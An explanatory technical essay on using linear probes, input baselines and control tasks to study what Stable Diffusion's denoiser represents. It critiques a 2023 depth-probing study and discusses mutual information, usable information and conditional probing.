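# Control tasks and baselines for linear probes on noisy diffusion latents

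## What it means to probe a noisy latent

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on the internal activations of a neural network, which are the numbers its layers compute from an input. If the probe correctly predicts a property on held-out examples, that property is decodable from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for image classifiers, and by the time *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed it, it was one of the main ways of studying language models. Researchers now also apply it to image generators, especially latent diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. For instance, they have tested whether such a model represents the depth of the scene in the picture.

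An accurate probe does not settle that question. The network receives a text prompt and, at most steps, a partly denoised image, so a property can be present in its activations because it was present in its inputs. A probe with enough weights can also fit labels that have little to do with the activations. Researchers test for these possibilities by training the same probe on an untrained network's activations, on the inputs, or with randomly assigned labels. Which comparison matters most depends on what the network receives at each step.

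### Latent diffusion

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) splits image generation into two separately trained parts. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and whose decoder turns a latent back into an image. The second is a diffusion model that works only on latents, so it takes much less computation to train and run than one that works on pixels. In Stable Diffusion v1, an open model that appears in many probing studies, the latent is an eighth as wide and an eighth as high as the image and holds four numbers at each position, according to the model card on Hugging Face. A 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with 16,384. The latent keeps the layout of the image, so a dog on the left of the image is also on the left of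 the latent.

To train the diffusion model, one takes the latent x_0 of a real image and mixes it with noise:

x_t = √(ā_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of the same shape, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and t is the noise level, which runs from 1 to 1,000 in Stable Diffusion. The number ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Its definition treats the noise as being added in small steps, one per level. Step s multiplies the previous array by √(1 − β_s) and adds noise of variance β_s, where β_s is a small number fixed in advance. Because a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, the first t steps can be combined into the single formula above, with ā_t equal to the product of (1 − β_s) over all levels up to t. The signal-to-noise ratio is ā_t / (1 − ā_t).

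Even the noisiest input in Stable Diffusion's training is only nearly pure noise and still contains a trace of the image. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates this input as 0.068·x_0 + 0.998·ε. The trace contains the image's coarsest features, such as the average of each of the latent's four channels.

The denoiser is a network that takes x_t, the level t and an encoding of the prompt, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the ε in the mixture. In Stable Diffusion v1 it is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the array in stages and then enlarges it again. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) notes that transformers have since become the dominant architecture for image generation. Some models also predict a different target, either x_0 or the difference ε − x_0. *We Have Been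 Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of target affects the depth at which information about image content peaks, so a result about the middle layers of one model may not hold for another.

Generation starts from x_T, an array of pure noise set by a random seed. The denoiser estimates the noise in it. The sampler, which is simple arithmetic outside the network, uses that estimate to compute a predicted clean image, then mixes this image with slightly less noise than before. The result is the denoiser's next input. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the sampler can skip most of the noise levels and can work without adding fresh randomness. With such a deterministic sampler, the initial noise and the prompt together determine the finished image.

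The prompt enters at every one of these steps. A text encoder turns it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and this list is the prompt embedding. Rombach and colleagues connected it to the U-Net through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image activations, one for each position. The keys K and values V come from the prompt embedding, and d is the dimension of a query. For each position, the layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The U-Net has these layers at several depths. From the first one onwards, the activations at every position mix information from the image and the text.

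### Fitting a linear probe

The probe of Alain and Bengio takes the activation vector h from one layer and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where p contains a probability for each class. For a numerical property such as depth the softmax drops out, and the prediction is just Wh + b. Training adjusts only W and b, while the weights of the network stay frozen. The fit is a convex problem, which means that it has no poor local minimum for the training to get stuck in.

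A denoiser layer outputs a grid, so h can be defined in several ways. Take a layer with 32 × 32 positions and 640 numbers at each. A per-position probe uses the 640 numbers at one position as h and applies the same W everywhere, so a two-class probe has 1,280 weights and outputs a map. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes of this type to look for depth in Stable Diffusion, and enlarged the predicted map to the size of the image. A flattened probe uses the whole grid as one vector of 655,360 numbers and needs more than 1.3 million weights for the same two classes. A pooled probe first averages the grid, or a region of it, down to 640 numbers.

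These designs differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Each image provides 1,024 training examples for the per-position probe but only one for the flattened probe, although neighbouring positions are far from independent. With a few hundred images and 655,360 features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on its training set. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with a classifier whose early layers had a few million features. They warned that measurements from an overfitted probe would be "entirely meaningless", and suggested pooling the features or keeping a fixed random subset of them. Testing on held-out images detects the crudest memorisation, but it misses cases where the training and test images share some regularity unrelated to the concept.

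Position is one such regularity. Averaging over the whole grid loses most of the difference between left and right. A per-position probe keeps that difference but has no direct information about position. It can still recover position if the activations encode it, as they do in other vision networks. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), linear probes trained on 1.28 million image patches recovered each patch's place in the grid from the ordinary activations. If the same holds in a denoiser, a depth probe could score moderately well by predicting that the bottom of every picture is close to the viewer.

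### Real photographs and generated images

Researchers collect activations for probing in two ways. One starts with real photographs whose labels are known. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues encoded photographs from annotated datasets as latents, added noise at a chosen level, passed each noisy latent through Stable Diffusion's U-Net once, and averaged the activations over each annotated region. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to predict relations between pairs of regions, such as whether one object supports another or which of the two is farther away.

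The noisy latent usually still contains much of the information a probe is looking for. Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *CleanDIFT*, list 50, 100 and 261 as typical noise levels for extracting activations. On the Stable Diffusion schedule that Lin and colleagues give, even the latent at level 261 is about 0.81·x_0 + 0.59·ε, so much of the photograph remains. A probe may therefore be accurate mainly because of information already in the latent, with little contribution from the denoiser. The added noise also affects the activations. Stracke and colleagues found that activations computed from pure noise account for a substantial share of the variance at level 261. Because the experimenter draws that noise independently of the label, it can lower a probe's score but can't reveal the label. An empty prompt doesn't reveal the label either, but a prompt that names the object's category,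 as in one of their tests (which matched points between images), would reveal it to any probe for object type.

The alternative is to record activations while the model generates an image from scratch. There is no picture to label yet, so researchers take the label from the finished image, usually using another network. Chen and colleagues used off-the-shelf networks for depth estimation and object segmentation. Such a probe uses activations from an early step to predict the labelling network's output on the finished image, including its mistakes.

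Generation from pure noise removes one confound, because x_T contains no photograph that the latent could leak at the first step. It adds others, because the prompt and the initial noise now influence the label as well as the activations. Probe results are also harder to interpret than with one-off noising of photographs, because from the second step onwards the noisy latent contains the results of the denoiser's earlier passes. If a probe on the latent at step 10 finds the dog, the network may well have put it there during steps 1 to 9. The probe's success shows that the activations at step 10 add little, but it leaves open whether the network computed the dog's position earlier.

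In *Diffusion Hyperfeatures*, Luo, Dunlap and colleagues (2023) used inversion, a procedure that lies between the two. It starts from a real photograph and runs the deterministic steps backwards, towards noise, so that each input is an earlier output of the model. They found the resulting activations more faithful to the photograph than those from one-off noising. A probing study that uses inversion has known labels, but the network has already processed the inputs, so the difficulty about earlier steps applies again.

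### Five explanations for one accurate probe

Suppose a probe on some layer predicts "there is a dog on the left" with high accuracy. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Possible cause | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The trained network computed it | Untrained or scrambled-weight baseline: the same probe on the same architecture with random or shuffled weights |
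| The prompt contained it | Input baseline: a probe on the prompt embedding |
| The noisy latent already showed it | Input baseline: a probe on x_t |
| The initial noise determined it | Input baseline: a probe on x_T |
| The probe memorised it | Control task: the same probe with randomly assigned labels |

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than it sounds. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, its random layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Beating this baseline shows that training made a difference, but not that the network computed the dog's position from anything less obvious than the prompt, because networks also learn to pass on the prompt.

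If the prompt is "a dog to the left of a bench", the network needs little computation to process the word "dog" but more to turn "left" into a region of the grid. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces part of that conversion to particular attention heads, which pass information from words such as "above" to the image positions at the first step, before the latent contains any picture. A probe could find the left side marked out in those activations, in which case the prompt contained the fact and the trained network also computed something from it.

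The noisy latent can contain a detectable trace of the dog well before a person would notice it. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, while natural images are concentrated in the lowest ones. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that keeping only the lowest frequencies of a noised image recovers its coarse content. A large dark dog on snow is mostly coarse content. A linear probe on the flattened x_t can also average over wide areas, but a per-position probe on x_t has only four numbers as input, so a low score from the per-position probe is weak evidence that the latent has no information about the dog.

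In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images from 20,000 initial noise arrays and found patches of noise that tend to attract an object to their location, whatever object the prompt names. They then trained an object detector on the noise alone. For sports balls, it reached a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.325. When they shuffled the annotations, so that each noise array was paired with the object positions from another, the score was still 0.201. More than half of the detector's score therefore needed no information from the particular noise array, presumably because objects often land near the centre, but the rest did. A detector that also had to name the class scored only 0.091, which suggests that the noise affects where an object appears much more than what it is.

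Ban and colleagues also prompted for an object "on the right side" while starting from noise that favoured the left. The object appeared on the right in 35.0% of images and on the left in 32.5%. The remaining images had duplicated objects or were hard to judge. So in the dog example, "dog" could come from the prompt and "on the left" from the seed. In that case, a probe would need both the prompt embedding and the initial noise to predict the animal and its position.

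A probe can memorise labels itself. To test for this in language models, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, which "by construction can only be learned by the probe itself" (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). If a probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the network. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies.

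### Dice overlap and root mean squared error

Studies that predict a map need a score for it. For a yes-or-no map, such as "dog" against "everything else", the usual one is Dice overlap. If A is the set of pixels that the probe marks and B is the set that the label marks, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 0 when the probe marks none of the object's pixels and 1 when it marks exactly those pixels. If the dog covers 1,000 pixels and the probe marks 1,200, of which 800 are correct, the score is 1,600 / 2,200, or about 0.73. A useless probe can score well above 0. If the object fills 30% of the picture, a probe that marks every pixel scores about 0.46.

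For a numerical map such as depth, the score is root mean squared error (RMSE). With n pixels, predictions ŷ_i and labels y_i,

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ(ŷ_i − y_i)²]

A lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) is better, and 0 is perfect. RMSE is in the units of the label, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the labels vary. A probe that ignores its input and always predicts the mean label has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the labels. If the labels are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a probe with an RMSE near 1 has learned almost nothing.

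## The controls in a 2023 study of depth in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on captioned images without depth data, yet it generates rooms and streets with plausible perspective. Chen and colleagues used linear probes to test whether its denoiser represents a scene's depth while generating the image. Their paper includes an untrained baseline, a comparison with the autoencoder and interventions on the activations, but no input baselines or control task.

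### Images, labels and probes

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 sampling steps and a different prompt and initial noise for each. The prompts were captions from LAION-Aesthetics v2, a collection of web images that the model's developers had used to fine-tune it. They then removed sexual and violent images, visibly corrupted ones (about 10% of the set), and pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. They also removed images in which their labelling network found no object. Of the 617 images left, they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them.

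Two existing networks produced the labels from the finished images. TRACER labels each pixel as part of the most eye-catching object or part of the background. MiDaS estimates depth from a single image. Its values are relative and proportional to the inverse of distance, so they show that a chair is closer than the wall behind it but don't give either distance in metres.

The probes read the outputs of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers, which share information among all positions in a grid. The grids range from 64 × 64 positions with 320 numbers each to 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 each. Chen and colleagues trained a separate per-position probe for every combination of layer, step and property, 480 in all. An object probe had 640 to 2,560 weights, and a depth probe had half as many.

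Chen and colleagues chose self-attention layers because probes on them had performed better than probes on the U-Net's convolutional layers in a preliminary comparison. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, and probes on the convolutional layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that a 3 × 3 filter covered much of the picture. They concluded that the network needs access to the whole image to represent depth.

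### Accuracy at early and late steps

| Activations | Step | Object mask (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised denoiser, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's self-attention layer | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder's self-attention layer | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

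Almost all of the improvement came in the first five steps. By step 2 one probe could outline the main object, and by step 5 another could predict the layout of a hotel room, although the decoded images would have looked mostly like noise to a person. At the last step, the predicted masks included people's limbs and chair legs.

Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues later repeated the probing in *From Pixels to Pictures*, using 617 images from the same version of the model. They also obtained a Dice score of 0.85 for the object mask. For depth, they measured the correlation between prediction and label, which they give as 0.74 in a table and 0.84 in the text. They added a probe for shading, which had a correlation of 0.64. Their study supports the original accuracy figures but adds little about what produces that accuracy, because it has no untrained baseline.

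Comparing layers within the trained network gives some evidence about the cause. Chen and colleagues list depth errors at step 15 for several layers, including two in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid and three in the half that enlarges it. All five have 16 × 16 positions with 1,280 numbers each, so the probes have the same number of weights and the same resolution. The errors are 0.559 and 0.519 in the shrinking half and 0.474, 0.485 and 0.522 in the enlarging half, which is lower on average. The denoiser receives the same inputs at that step whichever layer is probed, so most of this improvement presumably comes from processing inside the network, but it is small compared with the gap between the trained and randomised networks.

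### Editing the activations

A probe can succeed on information that the denoiser never uses. On their project page, Chen and colleagues accept that accuracy alone can't distinguish causation from correlation, and they present their interventions as the test. They shifted the object mask of each test image in five different ways, by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Then they generated the image again with the same prompt, initial noise and weights, but stopped at chosen layers to adjust the activations until the frozen probe predicted the shifted mask. They continued generation from the altered activations.

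If the denoiser uses these activations to place the object, the object in the new image should lie under the shifted mask. Chen and colleagues ran TRACER on the new images and found a median Dice score of 0.69 between its masks and the shifted ones. The original images scored 0.46 against the same shifted masks. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map, and the median RMSE was 0.63 with the intervention and 1.02 without it. They edited the object mask during the first five steps, in the self-attention layers of the denoiser's upsampling half. They edited depth during the first three steps, in all 16 self-attention layers. Editing the later steps did not effectively move the object.

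This is good evidence that the denoiser uses the edited activations, because random damage would rarely move an object to the requested place. It is weaker evidence that the denoiser uses exactly the direction the probe found. With two classes, the gradient of the probe's loss at each position is a multiple of w_object − w_background, the difference between the probe's two weight vectors. Plain gradient descent would therefore change the activations only along this direction. Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately, so their edits could also change the activations in other directions. They did not compare these edits with equally large edits in random directions.

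The interventions also don't show where the information came from. Suppose the initial noise makes an armchair on the left more likely, and the first layers only copy that information into the activations. Editing the copy would still move the armchair, just as it would if the network had computed the position from the prompt in some complicated way. The experiment does show that the prompt and initial noise don't fix the layout on their own, since changing the activations while keeping both the same produced a different arrangement.

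### The input to the randomised network

To find out how much a probe could achieve without a trained denoiser, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a "randomized LDM" (latent diffusion model). Judging by their account of earlier work, this seems to be an untrained network with newly initialised weights rather than shuffled ones. They report its scores only for step 15. They don't specify which latents it received, so the published description fits two possible experiments. The README in their code repository lists a notebook for the interventions and an archive of trained probe weights, but it doesn't describe the randomised network.

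One possibility is that the randomised network received the latents that the trained model had produced. That would be a strict comparison, since only the weights differ. At step 15 these latents contain a nearly finished picture, yet the probe recovered little from the network's activations. Reporting only this last step would then do little harm, because the same network would probably have done no better on the much noisier latent at step 5.

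In the other, the randomised network ran all 15 steps itself. Its outputs would not be estimates of the noise, so the sampler would have turned the initial noise into another array with no image to decode. The labels would have had to come from the trained model's images for the same prompts and seeds. A probe would then be trained to locate a chair, for example, using activations computed from an array that never contained one. It would fail largely because the picture was missing, so the result would be little evidence of what random weights do to a picture that is present.

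*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) trained linear depth probes on a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches. On photographs of indoor scenes, the mean absolute error at the eighth layer was about 0.88 metres with trained weights and about 1.12 metres with random weights. Even the random-weight error was lower than that of always predicting the average depth. Training therefore reduced the error by only about a fifth, whereas it halved the RMSE in Stable Diffusion.

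One would expect the larger gap in Stable Diffusion if the randomised denoiser never received a picture, but the gap doesn't prove this. Sanghavi attributes the random network's success mainly to position as a clue to depth, since the transformer receives an explicit code for each patch's place in the grid. The Stable Diffusion images were more varied and included outdoor scenes and vehicles, so position would have helped a probe less.

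### What a useless probe would score

A probe could beat the randomised network's Dice score of 0.30 without using the activations, by marking every pixel as object. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the objects cover, but the interventions allow a rough estimate. The shifted masks overlapped the original ones with a median Dice score of 0.46. For a square object shifted by 105 pixels in both directions, that overlap implies sides of about 326 pixels, which would cover about 40% of a 512 × 512 image. If objects typically cover that much, marking every pixel as object would score about 0.57.

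The randomised network scored less than this because the probe marks a pixel as object only when it assigns object a higher probability than background. If background is more common, a probe that has learned nothing marks no pixels and scores 0. A probe that has learned, for instance, that the centre has a 45% chance of being object and the corners 10% also scores 0. The scores of 0.30 for the randomised network and 0.15 for the autoencoder at step 5 therefore don't measure how much information about the object was available. A measure without a cut-off, such as how well the probe ranks pixels by their probability of being object, would have been more informative.

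For depth, the paper doesn't give the scale of the labels, but its numbers are what one would expect if the depth maps had a standard deviation of about 1. The two weakest results, from quite different networks, are 0.95 and 0.96. The depth maps shifted for the interventions provide a rough lower limit. If two maps have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and correlation r, the RMSE between them is

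RMSE = s · √[2(1 − r)]

Without intervention, this RMSE was 1.02. Unless shifting a depth map makes it negatively correlated with the original, s is at least 1.02 / √2, or about 0.72. Always predicting the average would therefore give an error of at least about 0.72, clearly worse than the trained denoiser's 0.47.

If s is 1, an RMSE of 0.47 means the probe accounts for about 78% of the variation in depth, since 1 − 0.47² ≈ 0.78. The figure for the randomised network is about 10%. At step 5, it is already 72% for the trained denoiser, compared with 8% for the autoencoder's layer. These percentages are approximate because the calculation treats averages over images as if they came from one pooled set of pixels, but the difference between the trained and randomised networks is too large for that to matter.

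### Comparison models trained on clean images

Chen and colleagues argue that the denoiser represents the scene before it is visible. To support this, they ran TRACER and MiDaS on the image at each step. TRACER could not find the object in the early images, and MiDaS failed until step 11. However, they made these images by decoding the noisy latents directly, so both networks received noisy images after being trained on natural ones. The probes also had an advantage because each was trained on activations from the same step it was tested on.

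Kulkarni and colleagues gave partly denoised images to VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For a picture of a lemon, its top prediction during the first four steps was "dishrag", and for most images it predicted the right class only around step 12. They concluded that the diffusion model was not encoding the information in the image at the early steps. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because a classifier not trained on heavily noised images can fail to recognize a lemon that a classifier trained on noisy images of lemons would recognize.

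The comparison with the autoencoder is better, because Chen and colleagues trained new probes on its activations. To test whether the latent itself contains depth information, they probed the output of the autoencoder's self-attention layer, presumably the one in its decoder. At step 5 that layer was processing a noisy latent, although the autoencoder had learned to encode and decode clean images. The probes' poor scores of 0.15 and 0.96 could mean that the latent contained little information about the scene, or that the layer lost information when it received unfamiliar input.

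By step 15 the latent was fully denoised, so this problem no longer applied. The autoencoder's layer even had a slight advantage, because it received the latent after the last step, while the denoiser received the latent from before that step. The autoencoder's Dice score for the object mask was 0.71, fairly close to the denoiser's 0.85. Much of the object's outline can therefore be read from a finished latent after a little processing by a network with a different task. Depth was much harder to read, with an RMSE of 0.84 against the denoiser's 0.47. This is the paper's best evidence that the denoiser makes depth easier to decode than it is in the latent, but it applies only to the last step, and the paper's more surprising claim is about the early steps.

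### Missing baselines

A probe on the noisy latent would have tested the early steps directly. If the sampler spaced its 15 steps evenly, step 5 began near noise level 714, where the standard formula gives a latent of about 0.27·x_0 + 0.96·ε. Each position is mostly noise, but averaging over a block of 8 × 8 positions (64 × 64 pixels) reduces the noise from 0.96 to 0.12 and leaves broad features at 0.27 of their full strength. At step 5, a probe that averages over such blocks could therefore detect a large object that differs clearly from its background.

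A probe on the initial noise would help separate the seed's influence from that of the denoiser's first four passes. Ban and colleagues found that for nearly 2,000 of their 20,000 noise arrays, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place in all five images. *Guided Image Synthesis via Initial Image Editing in Diffusion Model* (2023) describes using the same effect to make objects appear in chosen regions by exchanging small blocks of the initial noise. It also reports that regions of noise tend to produce particular categories of object, whereas Ban and colleagues found little connection with category. Either result is enough to make the noise a possible source of the object masks that Chen and colleagues decoded at step 2.

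The prompt can also reveal an image's layout. Many captions on the web come from shops. One image in the follow-up study by Kulkarni and colleagues had the prompt "ZIGGY - EASY ARMCHAIR", which suggests a single large object in the middle of a plain background. A probe given the prompt embedding and the position of each pixel could predict a central blob for armchairs and a distant horizon for landscapes. It could not predict where the legs of a particular chair would be, so the prompt can't explain the finest details in the masks. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.85 depends on such details. Chen and colleagues had recorded the prompt and initial noise of every image, so they could have tested both inputs without generating new images.

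The paper also has no probe on the predicted clean image, the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture. At step 5 this estimate may already show a blurred but recognisable room. If MiDaS could recover the depth from it, the probe's success would be less surprising, because the scene would already be visible in the model's output.

Chen and colleagues didn't train probes on random labels either, though the risk of memorisation is small here. Each probe had at most 2,560 weights and was trained on 246 images with between 64 and 4,096 positions each, and the test images had different prompts and noise. The probes are more likely to have relied on the average layout of the images. Chen and colleagues considered it unlikely that the probes had memorised where objects appear, because the objects were so varied, but armchairs, dogs and cars may all tend to appear near the centre. *Latent Diffusion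 U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* reports that the intermediate activations of Stable Diffusion models contain a learned code for position. A probe on the trained network could use that code to predict the average mask or depth map. A randomised network would lack this code, so part of the gap between the two networks could come from position rather than anything specific to the scene.

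Pairing each image's activations with another image's labels, as Ban and colleagues did for their object detector, would measure how much of the result average layout explains. Average layout is very unlikely to explain all of it, because the predicted masks include limbs and chair legs.

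## What probe accuracy can show in principle

Chen and colleagues compared the denoiser's activations with those of a randomised network, but not with the denoiser's own inputs. Information theory implies that whatever a layer contains about the picture was already in the noisy latent and the prompt, so no probe can show that the layer added information, even with that comparison. But a probe can show that the network has put the information into a form that a simple classifier can read.

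### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a dog is equally likely to be in the left or the right half of a picture. The uncertainty about its side, called entropy, is then one bit. A signal that always gives the correct side removes the whole bit, one that is right 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits, and one unrelated to the dog removes nothing. For a label Y and a signal Z,

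I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the entropy before seeing the signal and H(Y | Z) is the average entropy afterwards. The definition assumes an observer who knows all the probabilities and can do any amount of calculation.

The data-processing inequality follows from this assumption. If Z is a function of X, anyone who has X can calculate Z, so Z can't have more mutual information with the label than X has. In a denoiser, the activations h_t are a function of the noisy latent x_t, the prompt embedding c and the noise level t. Therefore

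I(Y; h_t) ≤ I(Y; x_t, c, t)

This holds for both trained and untrained networks. Trained weights contain general knowledge, such as that dogs usually stand on the ground, but they are the same for every image and contain no facts about a particular one.

The inequality compares the activations with the whole input. A per-position probe reads the activations at only one position, but the network may have computed them from the entire latent, so they can contain more information about the label than the four numbers at the same position in x_t. A per-position probe may therefore do better on activations than on the latent simply because the network has moved information between positions.

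With a deterministic sampler, the inputs contain everything there is to know about the finished image. Song and colleagues write one sampling step, from level t to a lower level s, as

x_s = √(ā_s) · x̂_0 + √(1 − ā_s − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

Here ε̂ is the denoiser's noise estimate, x̂_0 is the predicted clean image and z is fresh random noise. If σ is 0, the random term disappears, so the initial noise x_T and the prompt c determine the image and any label that a network such as MiDaS computes from it. An ideal decoder could then give the label with certainty from x_T and c before the denoiser runs, but it would have to contain a copy of the denoiser, the sampler, the autoencoder and MiDaS. If σ is above 0, the image also depends on noise that the sampler has not drawn yet, and no layer can remove the resulting uncertainty.

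### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same inequality to question probing in general. They proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information. If q(y | h) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, then

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y | h)]

The last term is the probe's average log loss, which is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. A better probe increases the right-hand side, which brings the estimate closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

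"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" showed that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. Its example was BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine grammar, which is a fact about language. Similarly, a perfect probe on a denoiser layer that loses no information would measure how well the noise and the prompt determine the picture.

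Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from this ideal. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. BERT can't do worse in theory, because its vectors also identify the word, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages. In Turkish the shortfall was 4.2% of the entropy of the labels. They attributed these results to limited training data. The probes were evidently measuring, at least in part, how hard the labels were to learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks, and recommended that researchers pursue "ease of extraction" and define it more rigorously.

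Linear probes were originally meant to measure how easily information can be extracted from a representation. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block, although no layer can contain more information about the object than the input does. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) similarly describes how a linear probe's estimate of mutual information can rise from layer to layer while the true value falls. The rise is smaller with a more powerful probe.

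Linear extraction also matters because an attention layer begins by multiplying its input by weight matrices, so the information a linear probe can read is roughly what the next layer can pick out in one step. But when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

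### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition that takes the observer's limits into account. One first chooses a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Then

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label y given x, and "inf" means the lowest average loss that predictors in V can approach. The symbol ∅ means no input, so the predictor can use only the overall label frequencies. The usable information I_V(X → Y) is the reduction in loss from using X as input. It is never negative, because V must include predictors that ignore their input, and it is zero if X and Y are independent.

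If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer applies. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. But if V contains only ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about the label, and decrypting the message creates usable information.

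The definition also covers numerical labels. If V consists of linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the usable information is the label's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. The rough figures of 78% for depth in Stable Diffusion's trained denoiser and 10% in the randomised one are therefore estimates of usable information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a network computes depth in this sense, linear regressions on its activations explain more of the variance in depth than linear regressions on its inputs.

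The amount depends on V, but a comparison between two networks may depend on it less. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the inputs of convolutional layers in image classifiers from the layers' outputs. Where a layer compressed its input, larger decoders recovered more than linear ones. Yet when they compared the trained layer with a random layer, the same one preserved more under both the linear decoder and the largest decoder in 18 of 20 cases. Their task was reconstruction, so the result may not carry over to predicting labels such as depth.

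### Conditional probing

The usual comparison with an input baseline subtracts the accuracy of a probe on the inputs from that of a probe on the activations. This can mislead when the inputs and activations contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the prompt gives the dog's side for half of the images, and a layer contains the side only for the other half. Probes on the prompt and on the layer would be equally accurate, so the difference would be zero, even though the layer contains information the prompt lacks.

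Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed to give both probes the baseline B. One probe receives B joined to the activations h, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. If this is the negative of the log loss, the difference estimates the conditional usable information:

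I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The activations get no credit for what the probe could already read from B, and no penalty for leaving it out.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, a language model with an input layer that encodes each word separately and two further layers that use context. With simple subtraction, the first contextual layer exceeded the input layer by 0.20 bits for parts of speech and the second by only 0.16, which suggested that the second layer had lost grammatical information. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the information that the second layer seemed to have lost was already available from the input layer.

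For a denoiser, B would contain the noisy latent and the prompt embedding. Suppose the task is to tell whether a dog is in the left or right half of the finished image, and that the two positions are equally common. The accuracies below are invented.

| What the linear probe receives | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Prompt embedding only | 62% |
| Noisy latent only | 70% |
| Prompt embedding and noisy latent | 76% |
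| Prompt embedding, noisy latent and activations | 91% |

Using the activations raises the probe's accuracy 15 percentage points above what it achieves from the inputs. If each probe were equally confident about every image, and its confidence matched its accuracy, this would be a gain of about 0.36 bits out of 1. Studies should report log loss as well as accuracy, because the theory applies to log loss and accuracy can hide a gain. For example, if only 10% of images contain a dog, activations that raise the predicted probability of a dog from 10% to 40% for some images are informative, but accuracy doesn't change because the probe still predicts "no dog" for every image.

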